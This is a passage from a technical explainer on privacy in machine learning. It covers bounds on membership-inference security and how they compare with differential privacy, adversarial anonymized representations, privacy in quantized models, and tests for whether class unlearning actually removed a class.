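With 100 equally likely values and $t=0.05$, this means 9,900 samples, and the best attack then has an accuracy of at most 52.5%. This bound is not far off, because Aubinais and colleagues also proved that the best attack would reach at least 51.4% against the worst procedure. They proved that the balanced case is the worst one, so the guarantee holds whatever the share of non-members, which nobody knows in practice.

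The number of samples needed grows quickly with the detail in the data. A table with 10 yes/no columns has 1,024 possible rows, and if all are equally likely, the same guarantee takes about 102,000 samples. With 20 columns, it takes about 105 million. Real tables usually have some rows that are much more common than others, which lowers $C_K$. Most models also reveal far less than a full table of frequencies.

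A developer can also make the data coarser. In one experiment, clustering reduced images of handwritten digits to 20, 50 or 100 distinct values before training. With 1,000 training images, using 20 values lowered the classifier's accuracy from 98.9% to 96.3% and capped the best attack at 53.5%. With 100 values, accuracy was 98.6%, but the cap rose to 57.5%. A follow-up paper applies the theory to quantized models, which store their parameters with fewer bits.

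### Comparison with differential privacy

Differential privacy also limits membership inference. Its common $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ version lets a probability exceed the usual limit, a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, by a small amount $\delta$. Aubinais and colleagues derived the bound

$$\mathrm{MIS}\ge 1-(e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta),$$

which becomes useless once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.69, because the right-hand side is then zero or negative. Ghazi and Issa (2023), in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy*, give a tighter limit on total variation, which Aubinais and colleagues also cite in an appendix. It implies

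$$\mathrm{MIS}\ge(1-\delta)\,\frac{2}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

With $\delta=0$, the two bounds compare as follows.

| $\varepsilon$ | MIS at least (simple bound) | MIS at least (tighter bound) | Best attack at most (tighter bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.895 | 0.950 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.351 | 0.755 | 62.2% |
| 1 | no guarantee | 0.538 | 73.1% |
| 3 | no guarantee | 0.095 | 95.3% |

A high MIS does not imply differential privacy. A program that publishes the exact average height of a million people has an MIS close to 1, but it is not differentially private for any finite $\varepsilon$, because changing one record always changes the output. Aubinais and colleagues see this as a reason to have both concepts. Differential privacy is a way to make a procedure private, though often less accurate, while MIS measures how well a procedure resists one threat, whether or not anyone designed it to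 be private.

Two guarantees that put the same cap on attack accuracy can still differ in how well they protect. Differential privacy with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and an MIS of 0.95 both limit the best attack to 52.5%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, differential privacy allows a true positive rate of at most $e^{0.1}\times0.1\%\approx0.11\%$, while an MIS of 0.95 allows up to 5.1%, because total variation limits only the difference between the two rates. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) notes this weakness and adds the chi-square divergence, whose limit shrinks along with the false positive rate. In its experiments, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a total variation of 0.10 would have allowed a true positive rate of 10.1%, and the chi-square divergence lowered this to at most 0.92%.

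### Averaging over datasets and people

MIS is an average over all the training sets a developer might have drawn and all the people in them. It can certify a training procedure for a given population, but not a particular trained model or the safety of a particular person. Suppose a procedure publishes the full table of frequencies for 10,000 people, and one possible value has a probability of one in a million. The table is certain to contain that value if someone who has it is a member, but contains it only about 1% of the time if they are not. The table therefore almost reveals whether that person is a member, but people with the value are so rare that they lower MIS by only about a millionth.

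Aubinais and colleagues chose to average because, for any fixed training set, there is an attack that contains a list of its members and is always right. The best attack on any given model would therefore be perfectly accurate, however little the model revealed.

This is a good reason to average over training sets, but less clearly a reason to average over people. The paper expresses $\Delta$ as an average over possible samples $x$ of the distance between the model's usual distribution and its distribution when $x$ is in the training set. An auditor could in principle report the largest of these distances, or the share of people above some level, without running into the same problem.

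Other papers have raised similar concerns about attack experiments. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) argues that tests on average members and non-members do not support conclusions about individual records, and presents attacks for specific targets. *Lost in the Averages* (2024) goes further by measuring each record's risk within the particular dataset used for training. Its experiments on classifiers and synthetic data generators showed that averaging over datasets had misclassified a substantial number of records as low-risk.

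## Discarding information to protect privacy

An attacker cannot recover information that a model or representation does not contain, so one way to protect data is to discard whatever the task does not require. Piantanida studied this idea in communication networks before he applied it to machine learning. In *Secure Multiterminal Source Coding with Side Information at the Eavesdropper*, Villard and Piantanida (2013) considered a sender who compresses data for a receiver while an eavesdropper, who may already know something about the data, listens in. Heavier compression increases distortion, the error in the receiver's reconstruction, but it can also increase equivocation, the eavesdropper's remaining uncertainty. Piantanida's later papers on anonymized representations and on quantization both cite this work.

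### Hiding identity in a representation

Suppose an app needs to recognise a user's facial expression but not the user. It could turn each photo into a representation on the phone and send only that to the developer, provided the representation no longer reveals who the user is. In *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks*, Feutry, Piantanida, Bengio and Duhamel (2018) trained networks to produce such representations. Each network has an encoder that turns the input into a representation, a predictor that predicts the useful label from it, and an adversarial predictor that predicts the person's identity.

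The encoder should help the first predictor and leave the adversary guessing, so its training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\left|\,\mathcal L_{\text{chance}}-\mathcal L_{\text{identity}}\,\right|.$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{label}}$ and $\mathcal L_{\text{identity}}$ are the average losses of the two predictors, where the loss on a sample is $-\log$ of the probability that the predictor gives to the right answer. $\mathcal L_{\text{chance}}$ is the loss the adversary would have if identities had nothing to do with the representations, and $\lambda$ sets how much anonymity counts. (The paper later restates the formula with a minus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward leakage and is presumably a misprint.)

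The absolute value penalises the encoder whenever the adversary does better or worse than chance. Simply maximising the adversary's loss could produce very large gradients, because the loss has no upper limit when the adversary can give the right person a probability arbitrarily close to zero. It would also hide people poorly. If an adversary is reliably wrong about people, its answers still depend on who they are, and someone else could learn to correct those answers.

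The order of training matters too. Feutry and his co-authors first trained the encoder with the label predictor, then froze the encoder and trained the adversary. After that they alternated, updating the two predictors for several passes through the data and then the encoder for several more. This gives the adversary time to adapt to each change in the encoder. When they updated all three parts at once, as in an earlier method for adapting models to new kinds of data, the network tended either to hide little or to also lose many of the features it needed for the useful task.

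### How little leakage is enough to identify someone

The paper includes a limit on every possible adversary, a version of a classic result called Fano's inequality. If $K$ people are equally likely and the representation has mutual information $I$ with identity, in nats, then any classifier's error rate $e$ satisfies

$$e\log(K-1)+H(e)\ \ge\ \log K-I,$$

where $H(e)$ is again the entropy of a bit, but in nats. With 30 people and 0.5 nats of leakage, the right-hand side is $3.40-0.50=2.90$. An error rate of 0.67 gives $2.26+0.63=2.89$ on the left, which is just too small, so every classifier must be wrong at least 67% of the time.

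Random guessing among 30 people would be right 3.3% of the time. Half a nat is only about 15% of the information needed to identify someone with certainty, yet it could let an adversary be right up to 33% of the time. With 0.1 nats, the limit is still about 14%. To make 30 people nearly indistinguishable, an encoder has to remove almost all information about their identity.

### Results on handwriting and faces

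The easiest test used Pen-digits, a handwriting collection later used in Piantanida's identity attack. A network trained specifically to identify writers could tell which of 30 people had written a digit about 40% of the time. As the team raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, the adversary's accuracy fell sharply towards the 3.3% expected by chance, while accuracy on the digits themselves stayed within the range of ordinary training runs, 97.65% to 98.45%. Even at $\lambda=0$ the adversary did much worse than the specially trained network, because the encoder had learned only to recognise digits.

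Expression is harder to separate from identity. FERG contains 55,767 computer-generated images of six cartoon characters showing seven expressions. Anonymization lowered the adversary's accuracy in identifying the character from 99.97% to 63.63%, while expression accuracy fell only from 97.36% to 96.05%. The adversary was still right more than three times as often as chance (19.83%). By Fano's inequality, the representation must have kept at least about half a nat of information on identity, out of roughly 1.8. With a much larger $\lambda$, accuracy on both tasks dropped to chance.

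Expression accuracy fell much more on JAFFE, which has only 213 photos of ten women. It dropped from 39.19% to 25.68%, or from 29 to 19 of the 74 test photos, while identity accuracy fell from 44.59% to 21.62%, against 10% for chance. Feutry and colleagues call this experiment a proof of concept and attribute part of the loss to the shortage of data.

### A stronger adversary may find more

Fano's inequality holds for every classifier, but it requires the mutual information, which nobody can compute exactly for such high-dimensional representations. Feutry and colleagues estimate it from the loss of their own adversary. On average, a predictor's loss is at least as large as the true remaining uncertainty, so a weak adversary makes the leakage look smaller than it is. In the example with 30 people, an adversary with a loss of 2.90 nats gives an estimated leakage of 0.5 nats. If a better adversary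 reduced the loss to 2.40 nats, the leakage would be at least 1 nat, and the cap on accuracy would rise from 33% to about 49%.

On Pen-digits, the accuracy they calculated from this estimate was close to the accuracy they measured, which they take as support for the method. But both numbers come from the same adversary, the one the encoder was trained against. A more demanding test would freeze the finished encoder and train new, larger adversaries on its representations from scratch. The paper does not report such a test, and they say that a statistical guarantee on the estimation error is beyond its scope. They also note that, unlike differential privacy, their method does not provide a stated level of privacy.

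Zhao, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, analysed a similar kind of training for a secret with two possible values. They assumed that the adversary used in training has unlimited capacity and that training reaches the ideal optimum. If $H^*$ bits of uncertainty about the secret then remain, anyone who sees only the representation must be wrong at least

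$$\frac{H^*}{2\log_2(6/H^*)}$$

of the time. This is a loose guarantee. When the representation hides a fair bit perfectly, $H^*$ is 1 and the formula promises an error rate of only 19%, although the true rate is 50%. Real adversaries also have limited capacity, so a developer still does not know $H^*$.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid a trade-off when the useful label is distributed differently in the two groups. If the label and the secret always coincide, hiding the secret also removes the information needed to predict the label. In their experiments on two real datasets, adversarial training gave the best trade-off among the methods they compared.

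### Does quantization protect training data?

Quantization also discards information, but developers use it to make models smaller and faster, so any privacy gain is a by-product. Aubinais, Formont, Piantanida and Gassiat (2026), in *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models*, developed a way to compare the privacy of different quantization methods without running any attacks. They released an earlier version in 2025 as *Membership Inference Risks in Quantized Models*. The comparison is meant to reflect MIS, the score that reaches 1 when no membership attack beats constant guessing.

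A quantized model has finitely many possible parameter settings. If every weight must be $-1$ or $+1$, for instance, a network with $d$ weights has $2^d$ possible settings. The theory assumes that training picks the setting with the lowest average loss on the training set. One setting, $\theta_1$, has the lowest expected loss on the whole population. If training almost always picks $\theta_1$ no matter who is in the training set, the model reveals almost nothing about those people. The proof bounds $1-\mathrm{MIS}$ above by twice the probability that training picks a different setting.

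This probability depends on how easily a few unusual samples can make another setting look better. The indicator is therefore

$$r=\frac12\min_{k>1}\frac{\left(\mathbb E[\ell(\theta_k,z)-\ell(\theta_1,z)]\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}[\ell(\theta_k,z)-\ell(\theta_1,z)]},$$

where $\ell(\theta_k,z)$ is the loss of setting $k$ on a random sample $z$. A higher $r$ means more security. Suppose there is one rival setting, whose loss is higher by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between samples. Over 1,000 training samples, the average difference has a standard deviation of about 0.032, so the rival wins only about 0.08% of the time and MIS is at least 0.998. If the gap is 0.05, the rival wins about 5.7% of the time and the guarantee falls to 0.89.

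The formula also explains why finer quantization tends to be less private. Finer quantization adds settings close to the best one. Near a smooth minimum, halving the distance to the best setting cuts the loss gap to about a quarter but the standard deviation only to about half, so the indicator falls to about a quarter.

Nobody can check all $2^d$ settings, so the researchers save the model at several points during training, quantize each copy, and compare their losses on validation data. They expect the settings that matter most to have low losses and to lie near the training path.

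To validate the indicator, they estimated MIS directly on artificial data. They trained 300 small classifiers on separate sets of 128 samples, then trained another network to predict whether a sample was in a classifier's training set from the classifier's weights, the sample and its loss. The indicator's ranking of quantization methods had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the direct estimate's ranking, where 1 means identical order. The indicator's ranking was stable after about 15 training runs, compared with about 150 for the direct estimate. However, the direct estimate relies on a trained attack, so a better attack might change the ranking used as the reference.

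The most private method allowed three values per weight, $-1$, 0 and $+1$, and set the smallest 90% of weights to zero. It ranked above a method that kept only the sign of each weight, even though three values take about 1.58 bits and a sign takes 1. This is probably because a weight that is nearly always zero carries little information. With 90% zeros and the rest split evenly between $-1$ and $+1$, the entropy is about 0.57 bits per weight, compared with up to 1 bit for a sign.

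The team then studied language models for drug discovery, where training data can be commercially valuable. They fine-tuned 20 copies of a small Qwen model on descriptions of molecules and applied common quantization methods at 1 to 8 bits. Most black-box attacks did no better than chance. The exceptions were attacks that compared the target with reference models trained on other samples, and they did worse against the quantized models that the indicator rated as more secure. The models that the indicator ranked as least secure were also the easiest to attack with LiRA, and those it ranked as most secure were the hardest.

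### What the protection costs

The researchers also quantized small networks that predict the properties of molecules. At 2 bits or more, classification accuracy stayed about the same but privacy did not improve. Stronger quantization improved privacy but lowered AUROC by roughly 10%. AUROC here measures how well the network separates positive from negative cases, not members from non-members. Tasks that required predicting a number fared much worse. The table shows one task of each kind, with results averaged over four ways of representing molecules. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means always predicting the average would have been better.

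| Precision | Crosses the blood-brain barrier? (AUROC) | Solubility in fat ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.6% | 0.552 |
| 4 bits | 89.5% | 0.404 |
| 3 bits | 89.5% | −0.037 |
| 2 bits | 89.0% | below −1 |
| 1.58 bits, 90% zeros | 80.4% | below −1 |
| 1 bit | 80.0% | below −1 |

A classifier only needs to put molecules on the right side of a boundary, while regression needs precise values. The quantized regression models still ranked molecules in roughly the right order, so they might be useful for choosing which to test first. Aubinais and colleagues acknowledge that they found no method with both high security and strong performance.

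The theory also assumes that the quantized model has the lowest training loss any quantized setting can achieve, but post-training quantization only rounds the parameters of a finished model, which does not guarantee this. The evidence that the indicator works for real models therefore comes mostly from the experiments, which show that it can rank methods but not that it can certify a particular level of security.

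Independent studies have found a similar threshold. In *Bits for Privacy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025) attacked image classifiers with LiRA at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Models with 4-bit weights leaked about as much as the originals. On CIFAR-100, LiRA found 37.65% of members in the original model and 21.96% after one method reduced the weights to 2 bits. At 1.58 bits, LiRA found only 0.31%, while the model's test accuracy fell from 70.22% to 62.35%.

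Fu, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, ran eight attacks against six quantization methods. The strongest attack on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 was 89.0% accurate at full precision and between 78.5% and 88.5% at 4 bits. At 2 bits most attacks were close to chance, but two of the methods also left the classifier with a training accuracy of about 1%, which is chance with 100 classes. The damage was greater than in Zhang's tests, probably because Fu and colleagues also quantized activations, the values that pass between layers, while Zhang and colleagues quantized only the weights.

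How well quantization protects privacy depends on more than the number of bits. On a MobileNet trained on another image dataset, CINIC-10, 4 bits were enough to make most attacks nearly useless. Fu and colleagues found that quantization had made this model's predictions about equally uncertain for members and non-members, whereas the ResNet's predictions still differed between the two groups. They conclude that developers should not rely on quantization for privacy. They also mention attacks that compare the outputs of a model's original and compressed versions, so a developer who offers both may give attackers extra information.

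### Classes that survive unlearning

Researchers who study class unlearning have tested finished representations by trying to recover the information they supposedly no longer contain, a kind of test that the 2018 anonymization paper lacks. In face recognition a class can be a single person, so a failure to unlearn it may affect someone who asked a company to delete their data. The surest way to remove a class is to retrain the model without it, but this is expensive, and most developers would rather adjust the existing model.

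Such an adjustment can be superficial. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) showed that changing only the final classification layer can bring accuracy on the unwanted class close to zero and preserve accuracy on the others, while leaving the representations unchanged. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) examined SalUn, a popular method that changes only the weights it identifies as most relevant to the class. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights worked just as well, and so did changing all of them. In each case, on CIFAR-10, a recovery test succeeded about 52 percentage points more often than on a model retrained without the class, apparently because about 92% of the unlearning signal falls on the last layers whichever weights the method selects.

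Recovery tests that use real images of the missing class have a weakness, because the new classifier may learn the class afresh from those images. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, avoid this by using no real data to recover it. Their auditor knows which class is missing and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw random vectors in the space of representations and let the model's final layer classify them.
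2. For each remaining class, keep the vectors that the model classifies most confidently, with their labels, so that the model does not lose these classes.
3. Also keep the vectors it classifies least confidently, which probably lie near the boundaries between classes, and relabel them as the missing class.
4. Retrain only the final layer on these vectors, then test it on real images.

Dehghani and her co-authors proved that the random vectors push the final layer in the right direction, for at least one training step, if their average points closely enough in the same direction as the average representation of the missing class. The vectors do not otherwise have to resemble real images of that class. An auditor without real images cannot check this condition and can only find out whether the vectors work by trying them.

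Dehghani and colleagues tested unlearning methods on three image datasets and three types of network, and scored each method by how much of the removed class could be recovered and how well the network still recognised the other classes. Several leading methods allowed substantial recovery. Some of this may not be due to failed unlearning, because a network that can tell many kinds of objects apart may also separate one it has never seen. Habbati and colleagues had the same problem on CIFAR-100, where even retraining from scratch did little to prevent recovery. Dehghani and colleagues therefore compared each model with one retrained without the class, and only some of the methods allowed more recovery than retraining did. Even for those methods, they do not claim that the model has memorised particular training images.
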